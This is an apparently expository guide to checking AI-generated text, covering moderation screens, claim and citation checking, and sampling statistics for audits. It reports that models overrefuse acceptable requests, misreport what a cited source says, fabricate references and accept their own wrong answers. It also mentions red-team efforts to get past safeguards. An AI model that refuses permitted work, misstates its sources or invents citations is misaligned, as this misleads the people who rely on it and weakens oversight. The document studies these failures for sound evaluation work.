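Text can be insulting without containing a rude word. One item in Hu's test argues that public schools should not admit disabled children. Two models flagged it, but OLMo did not. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* suggests that test results can overstate how well models detect such text, because many test sets contain threats in explicit, standard wording. A model can score well on them and still miss hostility that a writer only implies.

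Singh and colleagues found that Bluesky's moderation service typically labelled pornography within about seven seconds of posting, but took a median of 8.4 days to label a post as rude. They attribute the delay to greater reliance on human moderators. A social network can label a post after it appears, but a publisher that wants to screen an item before release has to either accept a less reliable automatic check for rudeness or have someone read the item.

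Screens also flag harmless text because it mentions a sensitive subject. In Hu's test, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B both flagged a sentence in which someone describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. OpenAI warns that a screen may even flag a reply that declines to help with something harmful, because the reply discusses the harm.

News is full of this material. Under its own rules, Llama Guard 4 flagged 15 percent of the harmless posts from news outlets and other verified organisations. At that rate, it would flag nearly 15,000 good summaries a day at the news service. The rate fell to 4 percent under Bluesky's policy, so much of the problem came from the model's own rules. Errors over quotations are harder to fix with better rules. The news service allows a quoted insult only where the story needs it, and a screen that checks only the summary cannot determine whether it does.

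False alarms affect some groups more than others. Among web sentences that at least one older filter had flagged, Stranisci and colleagues found that Llama Guard flagged 38 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 22 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 91 percent of the ones that guards flagged. The 91 percent isn't a false-alarm rate, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the students were deciding whether to remove text from a collection, not whether to publish it. But it suggests that these guards remove a lot of text about marginalised people that readers would find acceptable.

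There is less evidence on dialect. Stranisci and colleagues cite earlier studies in which classifiers mistook queer speakers' reclaimed slurs for abuse and performed worst on text by the communities they were supposed to protect. Hu's test covers only English and doesn't separate results by dialect, so a publisher can learn little from a good score about how a screen would treat African American English, for example.

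Less-used languages are likely to be a weak point too. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on exam questions in 14 languages. At its highest effort setting, the larger version answered 84 percent correctly in French but 60 percent in Yoruba. The test measures knowledge and comprehension, not screening, but a model that misunderstands exam questions in Yoruba will probably misunderstand some Yoruba insults. A publisher should test each language separately before relying on the screen.

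Sometimes an image and a text are offensive only in combination. "Time to take out the rubbish" is harmless as a caption for a picture of a bin but vicious for a picture of asylum seekers. OpenAI's moderation service accepts both images and text, but its hate score is based on the text alone. A model that considers both together might catch the insult, if it receives the whole page.

### Why a second screen helps less than expected

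Suppose the news service adds a second screen that also catches 90 percent of faults. The share of faults that get past both screens would be 1 percent, or 10 a day, only if the second screen also caught 90 percent of the faults that the first one missed.

Multiplying two screens' miss rates usually underestimates how many faults get past both, because some faults are hard for every screen. For example, if 80 of 1,000 faults are implied insults, each screen might miss 60 of those and 40 of the 920 easier faults. Each screen then misses 10% of all faults, so multiplying the rates gives 1%, or 10 faults that get past both. But even if the screens err independently within each group, about 45 implied insults and 2 easier faults will get past both, a total nearly five times the estimate.

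In OpenAI's image test, more violations got past both of the company's screens than their separate miss rates would predict. One screen examines the prompt before generation, and the other examines the finished image. Of the 685 violations in Images 2.0, the image screen missed 12.7 percent and the prompt screen missed 22.8 percent. If the misses were independent, about 20 images (2.9 percent) would have got past both, but 27 did. The prompt screen caught 77 percent of all the violations but only 69 percent of those the image screen missed.

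The gap is fairly small, and it almost vanished in the product's "thinking" mode, with 58 misses against a predicted 56. This is probably in part because the two screens check different things. An image can be shocking even when the prompt was mild, and vice versa. Two screens that check the same text would probably overlap more, particularly if their developers trained them on similar examples.

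Models often fail on the same questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and took the majority answer. The majority was right on 84.3 percent of the questions and the best single model on 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), models in groups of three also tended to fail together, and with high confidence. These results come from law and medicine rather than content screening, but they are a good reason not to treat agreement between several models as proof that an item is safe.

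A publisher can stop an item if any screen flags it, which avoids the problem with majority votes but produces more false alarms. If the news service's two screens each wrongly flag 2 percent of good summaries, and do so independently, false alarms rise from 1,980 to about 3,920 a day. In the example with implied insults, the service would flag 1,940 more good summaries to catch 53 more faults.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for an earlier image generator. Using thousands of conversations in which testers had tried to get past the generator's safeguards, OpenAI compared its blocking screens alone with the same screens plus a chat model that could refuse requests. Adding the refusals cut unsafe results from 4.5 to 2.9 percent but raised the share of acceptable requests that the system turned down from 5.9 to 14.4 percent.

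## Automatic checking of factual claims

Claim checks look for factual errors. Most split the text into separate claims, set aside those that nobody could check, find evidence for the rest, judge each claim against the evidence, and then combine the verdicts.

### From a summary to a verdict

Suppose the news service publishes an article about Harwick, an invented town. The council voted on Tuesday to close two of the town's five libraries in September, which will save £400,000 a year. A larger library will open in August to replace them. The model writes this summary:

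> Harwick council voted on Monday to close two of the town's five libraries. They will shut in September, saving £400,000 a year for road repairs. It is a sad day for the town's readers.

The first sentence contains a correct fact and a wrong one, so a single verdict on the whole sentence would barely help the person fixing it. The software therefore splits it into separate claims. The instructions in *ElementCheck* (2026) require each claim to contain one fact, make sense on its own, name specific things and be something a web search could settle. "They will shut in September" doesn't make sense on its own, so the software has to work out what "they" refers to and write "The two Harwick libraries will shut in September".

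Some claims can't be checked. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes how methods came to handle this. FActScore, an early method, split biographies into single facts and didn't suit other kinds of text. A later method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, using the neighbouring sentences as context. It would skip the "sad day" sentence, which is an opinion. If the service bans opinion in summaries, it needs a different check to enforce that rule.

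To check a claim in a summary, the software compares it with the original article. If the article is too long to compare in full, the software first retrieves the passages closest in meaning to the claim, and it can retrieve the wrong ones. If a chatbot's answer has no source attached, the software has to search the web for evidence.

A model then judges each claim:

| Claim | Evidence in the article | Verdict |
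|---|---|---|
| Harwick council voted to close two of the town's five libraries | Same | Supported |
| The council held the vote on Monday | Tuesday | Contradicted |
| The two libraries will shut in September | Same | Supported |
| The closures will save £400,000 a year | Same | Supported |
| The savings will pay for road repairs | No mention of roads | Undetermined |

The usual way to combine verdicts is to divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims, a formula set out in *FactCorrector* (2026). Here that gives 3 out of 5, or 60 percent. The score is useful for comparing models but is a poor rule for deciding what to publish, because an article with 19 correct claims and one false accusation would score 95 percent. The news service should hold any summary with a contradicted claim and have someone look at any undetermined claims.

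### Agreement with the source and truth

Each verdict in the table shows whether the article supports a claim in the summary, not whether the claim is true of Harwick. If the real saving is £40,000 and the reporter typed an extra zero, the summary repeats the mistake and the check correctly marks it as supported. The check is still worthwhile because it catches errors that the model adds, but a publisher shouldn't tell readers that such a summary has been fact-checked.

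Even sources written by experts can contain many errors. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared 98 clinicians' notes on medical consultations, drawn from two collections, with the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the averages in the two collections were 10.7 and 7.1 per note. A summary that agreed perfectly with one of these notes would repeat its errors.

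A true claim can also fail the check because the source doesn't contain it. If the summary had added that Harwick is in Yorkshire, the article might not have confirmed it. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) counts a statement as fabricated only if neither the document nor general knowledge supports it. A news service might reasonably be stricter and require everything in a summary to come from the article, since its editors have already checked the article.

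A summary can mislead even when every claim in it is supported. Suppose an editor changes Monday to Tuesday and deletes the claims about road repairs and sad readers. The summary now scores 100 percent, but it still omits the larger library that opens in August. Readers will think Harwick is losing two libraries and getting nothing in return.

### Matching quotations and references

A program can check quotations without a model's judgement by searching the source for the quoted words. This takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time, so it makes sense to run this check first.

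The program needs some tolerance. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) accepted a quotation if it was an exact copy, differed only in details such as capital letters and symbols, or had an ellipsis in the middle. *GRACE* (2026), which built a set of questions about Canadian law, needed another category because its model often joined the opening of a legal provision to the relevant subparagraph and left out the text between them. A simple search would have flagged these quotations as fabricated, although they were legally valid. Joined fragments are more dangerous in news, where combining parts of two answers can make a politician appear to say something new, so an editor should check them.

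A quotation check that tolerates too many differences from the source can miss changes in meaning. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses whether research is new, calculates a confidence score for each quotation, starting from the proportion of matching words, and accepts the quotation if the score exceeds 0.6. By that proportion alone, a ten-word quotation that has lost the word "not" would still score about 0.95.

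A language model can be worse than a text search at checking citations. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models notice when a legal citation points to the wrong page of the right case. Some of the legal passages quoted their source word for word. Among the hardest of these that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, the quoted words were missing from the page 92 percent of the time. In roughly two-thirds of all wrong acceptances, the models asserted that the page "expressly states" the point or directly supports it.

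Finding a quotation in its source proves only that the words are there. ChatGPT's "balanced and fair" quotation about Ukraine's minerals deal could have passed a word search because the words were real, though attributed to the wrong speaker. A genuine quotation also may not support the claim it accompanies. Zhang and colleagues asked 14 models to answer clinical questions and back every claim with a quotation from medical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 attached genuine quotations to 98.0 percent of its claims, but they fully supported only 37.1 percent. One answer advised starting low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the quoted guideline text recommended the aspirin without mentioning 12 weeks. Most of the missing support was elsewhere in the guidelines. When a second model searched the sections that Claude had read, the supported share rose to 85.1 percent.

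References are almost as easy to check, by looking them up in a database. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) did this for 40,840 references written by language models. It classed 21.7 percent as real and 42.9 percent as fabricated, and could not settle the other 35.4 percent. Gaps in a database can make real references look fabricated, but not the reverse, so the raw count overstates fabrication. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) therefore searched repeatedly by hand before calling any reference fabricated.

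Lookup tools have other weaknesses. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five of them and found that they often gave useful early warnings, but also misread references, had incomplete records and returned inconsistent results. The best model in *CiteCheck* (2026) classified 88.9 percent of references correctly. Wholly invented references were easy to reject, but small errors in the details of real ones were much harder to detect. *CiteAnchor* (2026) reports that two large AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, used automated reference checks in 2026 and passed the flagged references to human reviewers. Human review is sensible here because a failed lookup is a good reason to search further but weak evidence that a reference was invented.

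### Checking long generated answers

Judging ordinary claims is much less reliable than matching words. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, measured how often checkers accept claims that the evidence doesn't support. They used two collections of long answers in which each claim already had a correct label:

| Checker | Web searches per answer | Unsupported claims accepted, first collection | Unsupported claims accepted, second collection |
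|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 89% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 74% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 69% | 42% |
| SAFE | 107 | 64% | 66% |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 38% | 36% |
| EAVer, built on Qwen3-8B | 3 | 42% | 36% |

Without a search, even a strong model accepted a large share of the unsupported claims. Searching more didn't necessarily help. SAFE made over 100 searches per answer and still accepted about two-thirds of the unsupported claims. EAVer, the researchers' own system, groups claims about the same person or thing, searches only if it isn't confident about a group, and reuses what it finds. Training Qwen3-8B this way more than halved the share of unsupported claims it accepted. The best systems still accepted more than a third.

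*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, November 2026) shows in more detail how such a check goes wrong. The researchers had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about heart disease from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1 mini, split the answers into claims and compared each with five passages retrieved from the guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the claims that the checker had refuted. The researchers repeated this three times under each of four retrieval settings and audited all 606 claims that the checker refuted on its first pass.

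Of the 606 claims the checker flagged as errors, 284 (47 percent) were real errors. The checker misjudged 235 claims that agreed with the guidelines. Another 50 were correct according to some other source, and 37 followed a different edition of the guidelines. Anyone who relied on the checker's count would have reported about twice as many errors as it had correctly identified.

A single run caught only 36 to 41 percent of the 59 distinct errors that the audit confirmed, while three runs together caught 71 to 80 percent. That is a large gain for a few cents a question, but each extra run also adds false alarms. Two-thirds of the errors were near misses, such as a slightly wrong threshold or a recommendation stated more strongly or weakly than in the guidelines. These are easy to overlook when the rest of the sentence is right.

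A doctor reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted, without seeing any model's verdict. From this review, the researchers estimated that 3.2 percent of accepted claims were wrong. This rate is not comparable with Zheng and colleagues' figures, which measure something else. Most claims in the answers were correct, so even a small share of the accepted claims can be a large share of the errors. On the researchers' projection, the checker caught 284 wrong claims and accepted about 452, so it would have caught 39 percent of them. Because the doctor found only five errors, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 75 percent.

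Automatic rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors that the checker still flagged in the final answers. When the checker wrongly refutes a correct claim, the writer model may replace it with a false one. Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7 percent of final answers contained a genuine error, but this figure counts only claims that the checker still refuted at the end, not wrong claims that it accepted. For the news service, it would be safer to have the software flag the wrong weekday and let a person change it.

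### Planted errors in scholarly papers

Nobody knew in advance how many errors were in those medical answers, which is why the recall figures are so uncertain. Researchers can avoid the problem by planting errors themselves and counting how many a checker finds.

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 10 errors in each of 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. The first set of errors was too easy to catch, so Litvak made later ones subtler, partly by deleting important text. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 errors and cost about 30 cents a paper. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, all the systems caught 93.

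The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of preregistration (the plans that researchers record before a study) and a statement that the paper reported every measure and exclusion. Their absence would lead a careful reviewer to ask whether the researchers had reported only their favourable results, but none of the systems flagged that possibility.

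Pooling looks very effective here, but Litvak didn't measure false alarms. The 11 systems on the study's leaderboard produced 3,641 comments on the 10 papers, or about 364 per paper including duplicates. Some of the comments that matched no planted error were probably right, because the original papers had flaws too, but someone would still have to read them all. Litvak also used a language model to decide whether a comment matched a planted error and checked only some of its decisions by hand.

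Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, measured how often their checker for AI research papers raises false alarms and how often it misses errors. One GPT-5 model looks for objective errors, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and a second removes false alarms. On 60 published papers, the checker flagged 316 possible errors. The researchers read them all and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2 percent. To measure recall, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker caught 60 percent on average over three runs. It did best on mathematics, at 67 percent, and worst on cross-references, at 54 percent.

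The two figures come from different papers, and the precision sample included only papers in which the checker had already flagged something potentially serious. The checker could be less precise on cleaner papers. The second model's filtering may partly explain why precision was so much higher than in the cardiology study, but the tasks differ too much to be sure.

Both planted-error studies tested scholarly papers, so the news service shouldn't expect its own check to catch 60 or 71 percent of faults. Those checkers mostly looked for problems within long papers full of calculations, whereas a summary is short and can be compared against its source article, which should make a wrong date easier to find. Planted errors may also differ from those that models make naturally.

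The method is more transferable than the numbers. The service could take 100 good summaries, change a date in some, swap a speaker in others, delete an important qualification from the rest, and run its check on them. It should also check the unaltered originals to count false alarms. The problem with omissions probably applies here too, because other researchers have found it in generated text.

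### Looking for what is missing

Fox and colleagues tested checkers on notes that summarise medical consultations. They took correct notes and made a faulty copy of each, either removing a fact or adding or altering one. They then measured how often a checker scored the faulty copy below the original; chance would give 50 percent. Across eight designs, the rate was 79 to 94 percent for added or altered facts but only 50 to 63 percent for omissions. Rewording the instructions, asking eight times and asking explicitly about completeness didn't make any of the checkers usable for checking a single note.

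Checking each sentence in a note can't reveal a fact that was left out, so the researchers had the software list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version caught 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of the complete ones. Another version, which did everything in a single prompt, caught 36.9 percent and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent. This was an improvement, but both versions still missed most of the notes with omissions.

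For the Harwick story, this reversed check would list the new library and find it missing from the summary. It would also find many other facts missing, because a summary is supposed to leave out most of the article. Somebody has to decide which omissions matter, and models don't reliably agree. When Fox and colleagues asked two models to grade the importance of medical facts without written criteria, their kappa was 0.18. A different pair of models, given criteria, reached 0.66. A news service could write similar criteria, for example that a summary must include anything that reverses or heavily qualifies its main point.

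### Does a related model share the writer's mistakes?

If the same model writes and checks the content, or if the two models were trained on much the same text, the checker may miss the writer's errors because it shares them. This is a serious objection to claim checking, and good evidence supports it.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images and then judge wrong answers without knowing which model had written them. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much, because the model repeated the same error or a compatible one 79 percent of the time.

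Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models on nine tests and found that having one model check another's answers worked best when the two came from different model families. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the writer's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Checking also helped less with factual recall than with mathematics or logic. A sudoku is easier to check than to solve, but checking a date takes the same knowledge as supplying it.

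Using another developer's model as the checker only partly avoids shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar errors, but so do more accurate models in general. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models all failed on about 3 percent of the questions in two tests, so no vote among them could have produced the right answers. Errors may also be harder to catch when the model that wrote the text is stronger. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), strong models make mistakes that are consistent with each other and look convincing, while weak models tend to contradict themselves.

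The most direct test of adding a second model is Song's (2026) *When Does a Second Model Help?*, which used 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably written. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7 percent of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7 percent. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third developer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work, which suggests that a different model does not help if it is a weak reviewer.

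The sources a checker can read may matter more than who built it. In most of these tests, the checker had to rely on its own knowledge or its own reading of an image. In the cardiology study, Masimov and colleagues used GPT-5.4, which had written the answers, as a second judge and gave it the guideline passages. It refuted 234 of the 284 confirmed errors, or 82 percent. Another model had already caught these errors, so they were probably easier than average to detect. Still, GPT-5.4 would not have rejected so many of its own claims if it had simply relied on its memory.

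The objection is therefore strongest when the chatbot and the checker both work from memory. It is much weaker for a summary, because the checker can read the article. The news service should always supply the article and, if it can afford to, use an equally strong model from another developer. It should also take note when two checkers disagree. In the cardiology study, the doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims. Of the 11 that GPT-5.4 had disputed, 3 were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89.

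## How many outputs to sample and what a clean sample shows

To estimate how many faults its checks miss, the news service can have people read a sample of the summaries that passed.

### Drawing a random sample

In a simple random sample, every summary has the same chance of selection. For example, software can give each summary a random number and pick the 500 with the lowest numbers. More convenient samples tend to mislead. The first 500 summaries of the morning may be mostly about overnight financial news, and the 500 that editors open are probably about the day's biggest stories.

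If a share p of all summaries is faulty and reviewers read n of them, the binomial model gives the chance that exactly k are faulty:

P(k faults) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The model assumes that every item has the same chance of being faulty and that one fault doesn't make another more likely.

If 1 percent of summaries are faulty, a daily sample of 500 contains five faults on average. But the count will fall between one and nine on about 96 percent of days, so the sample's fault rate can range from 0.2 to 1.8 percent while the model stays the same. An editor who sees three faults on Monday and seven on Tuesday has no good reason to think the model got worse.

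The size of a sample matters much more than the share of the output it covers. A random sample of 500 outputs from 100,000 is about as informative as a random sample of 500 from ten million.

### What it means to find no faults

Suppose reviewers read n summaries and find nothing wrong. If the true fault rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit is the fault rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5 percent of the time:

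(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The resulting limit, 3/n, is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, for samples of more than 30 patients. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives the exact limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 300 clean items, the exact limit is 0.99 percent and the rule of three gives 1 percent.

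A clean sample of 300 therefore still allows a fault rate of 1 percent. Suppose the news service draws its 300 from the summaries that its screen passed. Their true fault rate is about 0.1 percent, so the sample will be clean about 73 percent of the time, even though the screen misses 100 faults a day. The service could conclude only that the screen misses no more than about 970 faults a day. Its reviewers find 900 faults among the flagged summaries, so the screen's recall could be as low as 48 percent.

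The "95 percent" means that if the fault rate were at the limit or higher, no more than one sample in 20 would come out clean. It is easy to misread this as a 95 percent chance that the fault rate is below the limit.

Finding one fault raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 percent for a sample of 300, and finding two raises it to about 6.3/n, or 2.1 percent. Correcting the one bad summary and then reporting a clean sample would be a mistake, because there are probably others like it among the summaries that nobody read.

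For rare faults, a clean sample is what a publisher should expect whether or not the system is safe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a system with a given fault rate would produce no faults at all:

| True fault rate | 250 outputs | 520 outputs | 2,100 outputs | 10,000 outputs | 100,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
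| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

An auditor needs to sample 299 outputs to get the chance of seeing no faults below 5 percent when 1 in 100 outputs is faulty. The number rises to 2,995 for a fault rate of 1 in 1,000 and 299,572 for 1 in 100,000. Reading 300,000 summaries at two minutes each would take 10,000 hours. Software could read them faster, but its false alarms would far outnumber the three or so real faults.

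Kaur argues that this does not make clean tests worthless. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 1 percent or 0.5 percent. A clean run on AdvBench shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14, which is strong evidence. If the two rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same clean run shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

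Comparing two models requires reading far more outputs than setting an upper limit on one model's harm rate. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1 percent harm rate. A publisher that switches models because the old one had five faults in 500 outputs and the new one had two is mostly responding to chance.

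The fault rate at which editors can stop reading everything depends on how long a published fault takes to put right. In Lijo's model of checking, an editor needs five minutes on average to find a fault and ten to repair it, while a published fault takes 600 minutes to put right. Checking is worth the time if the fault rate is above 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below this, editors would have to check 352 drafts and find no faults. For faults that take ten times as long to put right, such as a libel, they would need roughly 3,500 clean drafts.

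### When 1,000 answers count as fewer

The calculations so far assume that test items are independent, but often they aren't. Someone who needs 1,000 test questions may write 40 and have software produce 25 versions of each. If the model handles one version well, it will probably handle the other 24 well too, so reading those outputs adds little.

Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of items by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of items in each cluster and ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly results within a cluster resemble each other. With clusters of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 294 independent ones, and the limit after a clean run rises from 0.3 percent to about 1 percent. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation, but any positive correlation makes a faulty model more likely to produce a clean run.

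Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster. Kaur's example is Anthropic's published description of Claude 2, in which testers sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts, or 1.2 percent, had led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The rate per answer is more relevant to users, but it can't be calculated because the description omits how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

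A single answer isn't enough to tell whether a particular question is safe. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the verdict on one answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict on 20 answers for 92.5 percent of prompts. With three answers, agreement rose to 95 percent. A tester should ask a sensitive question many times to decide whether it is safe, but reading answers to different questions is a better use of time when estimating the overall fault rate.

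### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Suppose a retailer generates 1,000 product descriptions and wants to decide whether to publish them. It can use acceptance sampling, the factory method that Dodge and Romig popularised. The retailer picks a sample size n and an acceptance number c, the largest number of faulty descriptions it will tolerate in the sample. It publishes the batch if reviewers find c or fewer, and rejects it otherwise. The chance of acceptance is the sum of the binomial probabilities of finding 0, 1, 2 and so on up to c faulty descriptions.

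NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* defines the two risks of judging a batch by a sample. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a batch of acceptable quality, and the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a batch of intolerably poor quality. The operating characteristic curve, which plots the chance of acceptance against the fault rate, shows both.

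Demanding a spotless sample looks strict, but it handles good batches badly. These two plans are equally tough on a system with a 1 percent fault rate:

| Plan | 1% fault rate passes | 0.1% fault rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| Read 300, allow 0 faults | 4.9% | 74% |
| Read 775, allow 3 faults | 4.9% | 99% |

Under the first plan, a publisher would reject a system about a quarter of the time even if only one item in 1,000 had a fault. People who run such a test will soon learn to repeat it until the system passes, which removes the protection. If the publisher can check the extra 475 items, the second plan is better.

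Reading in two stages saves some of that work. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, starts from a plan for batches of 1,000 in which reviewers read 134 items and accept the batch if no more than three are faulty. This plan accepts 97 percent of batches with 1 percent faulty and 8 percent of batches with 5 percent faulty. In the two-stage version, reviewers read 88 items, accept the batch if at most one is faulty and reject it if four or more are. If two or three are faulty, they read another 88 and accept the batch if the total is no more than four. This version accepts 98 percent of batches with 1 percent faulty and the same 8 percent of batches with 5 percent faulty, and reviewers read only about 106 items on average when 1 percent are faulty.

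Reviewers can salvage a rejected batch of text by reading all of it and fixing the faults they find. The chapter gives an example with batches of 2,000, a sample of 50 from each, and up to two faults allowed in the sample. The average fault rate after inspection is at most about 2.7 percent, which occurs when the incoming rate is around 4.5 percent. Much worse batches end up with fewer faults because they nearly always fail and are then read in full. This limit holds only if reviewers find every fault in a rejected batch, which is optimistic for prose.

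A test of 200 or fewer items is too small to reliably detect a five-percentage-point drop in a system's pass rate. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) simulated release decisions based on 20 to 200 test items. A simple rule approved a new version if its observed pass rate was at most three points below the old version's. It approved 29 to 42 percent of versions whose true pass rate had fallen by five points. A more sophisticated statistical rule still approved 22 to 35 percent of them.

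### Reading more where the risk is higher

A random sample consists mostly of routine material. If 5,000 of the news service's 100,000 summaries accuse a named person of something or give health advice, a random sample of 1,000 will include only about 50 of them. The service could instead divide the summaries into two groups and draw 500 at random from each. This is stratified sampling. Suppose reviewers find 25 faults in the risky group and four in the other:

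| Group | Summaries a day | Read | Faults found | Estimated faults a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 5,000 | 500 | 25 | 250 |
| Other | 95,000 | 500 | 4 | 760 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 29 | 1,010 |

The raw fault rate in this sample is 2.9 percent, almost three times the rate in the full output, because risky summaries make up half the sample but only 5 percent of the output. Weighting each fault by the number of summaries it represents corrects this. Reviewers read one in ten of the risky summaries and one in 190 of the others, so each fault counts as ten in the risky group and 190 in the other.

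The extra reading cuts the margin of error for the risky group from about six percentage points either way to about two. It widens the margin for the overall estimate slightly, from 0.6 to 0.75 points. Most publishers should accept that trade, since a false accusation does much more damage than a clumsy sports summary.

A screen's scores can guide the sampling more finely. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes sampling likely violations more often, then weighting each one found by the inverse of its chance of selection. An item ten times as likely to be sampled counts for a tenth as much, so the estimate isn't biased even if the scores are poor. But every item needs some chance of selection. If the software never picks low-scoring summaries, the estimate will also leave out implied insults that the screen can't recognise.

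The paper also weights content by how often people saw it. A publisher auditing before release doesn't have those numbers, but it can usually guess that the lead story will have more readers than a county cricket report, and weight its sample by expected readership.

### Correcting for an imperfect checker

A publisher that can't have people read enough outputs may count the ones an automatic checker flags. The checker could be a screen or a grader (a language model instructed to judge outputs against written criteria). The share it flags can differ from the share that is faulty, but there is a standard correction for this.

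Specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that a checker correctly passes, so a 2 percent false-alarm rate means a specificity of 98 percent. The flagged share combines the faults caught with the false alarms:

flagged share = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which its inventors published in 1978 for medical screening:

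prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

The news service's screen has 90 percent recall and 98 percent specificity, and it flags 2.88 percent of summaries. The formula gives (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088 / 0.88 = 0.01, which matches the true rate of 1 percent.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains that an uncorrected count is too high when faults are rare, because false alarms outnumber missed faults, and too low when faults are common, because more faults are missed than falsely flagged. For this screen, false alarms and missed faults balance when about 17 percent of summaries are faulty.

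The correction depends heavily on knowing the specificity. If the service believed its screen's specificity was 97.5 percent, the same 2.88 percent would give an estimated prevalence of 0.43 percent. At 98.5 percent specificity the estimate would be 1.56 percent, and at 97 percent it would be below zero. Getting recall wrong matters much less here. An assumed recall of 80 percent would give an estimate of 1.13 percent.

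Impossible negative results occur in practice. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. The checker's specificity of 96.8 percent came from 94 labelled pairs, three of which it got wrong. The formula gives a negative estimate whenever the checker marks fewer than 3.2 percent of pairs as similar, and the researchers set those estimates to zero.

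To measure specificity, people label a set of outputs and compare their verdicts with the checker's. Lee and colleagues provide a margin of error that includes the uncertainty from this step. At the news service, labelling 1,000 good summaries would leave the corrected prevalence uncertain by about one percentage point either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. If people instead read 1,000 random summaries and counted the faults themselves, the margin would be only 0.6 points. When faults are rare, counting them directly is therefore a better use of the same labour. The corrected estimate becomes competitive if faults are more common, or if the service can reuse the labels for months because the checker's error rates stay the same.

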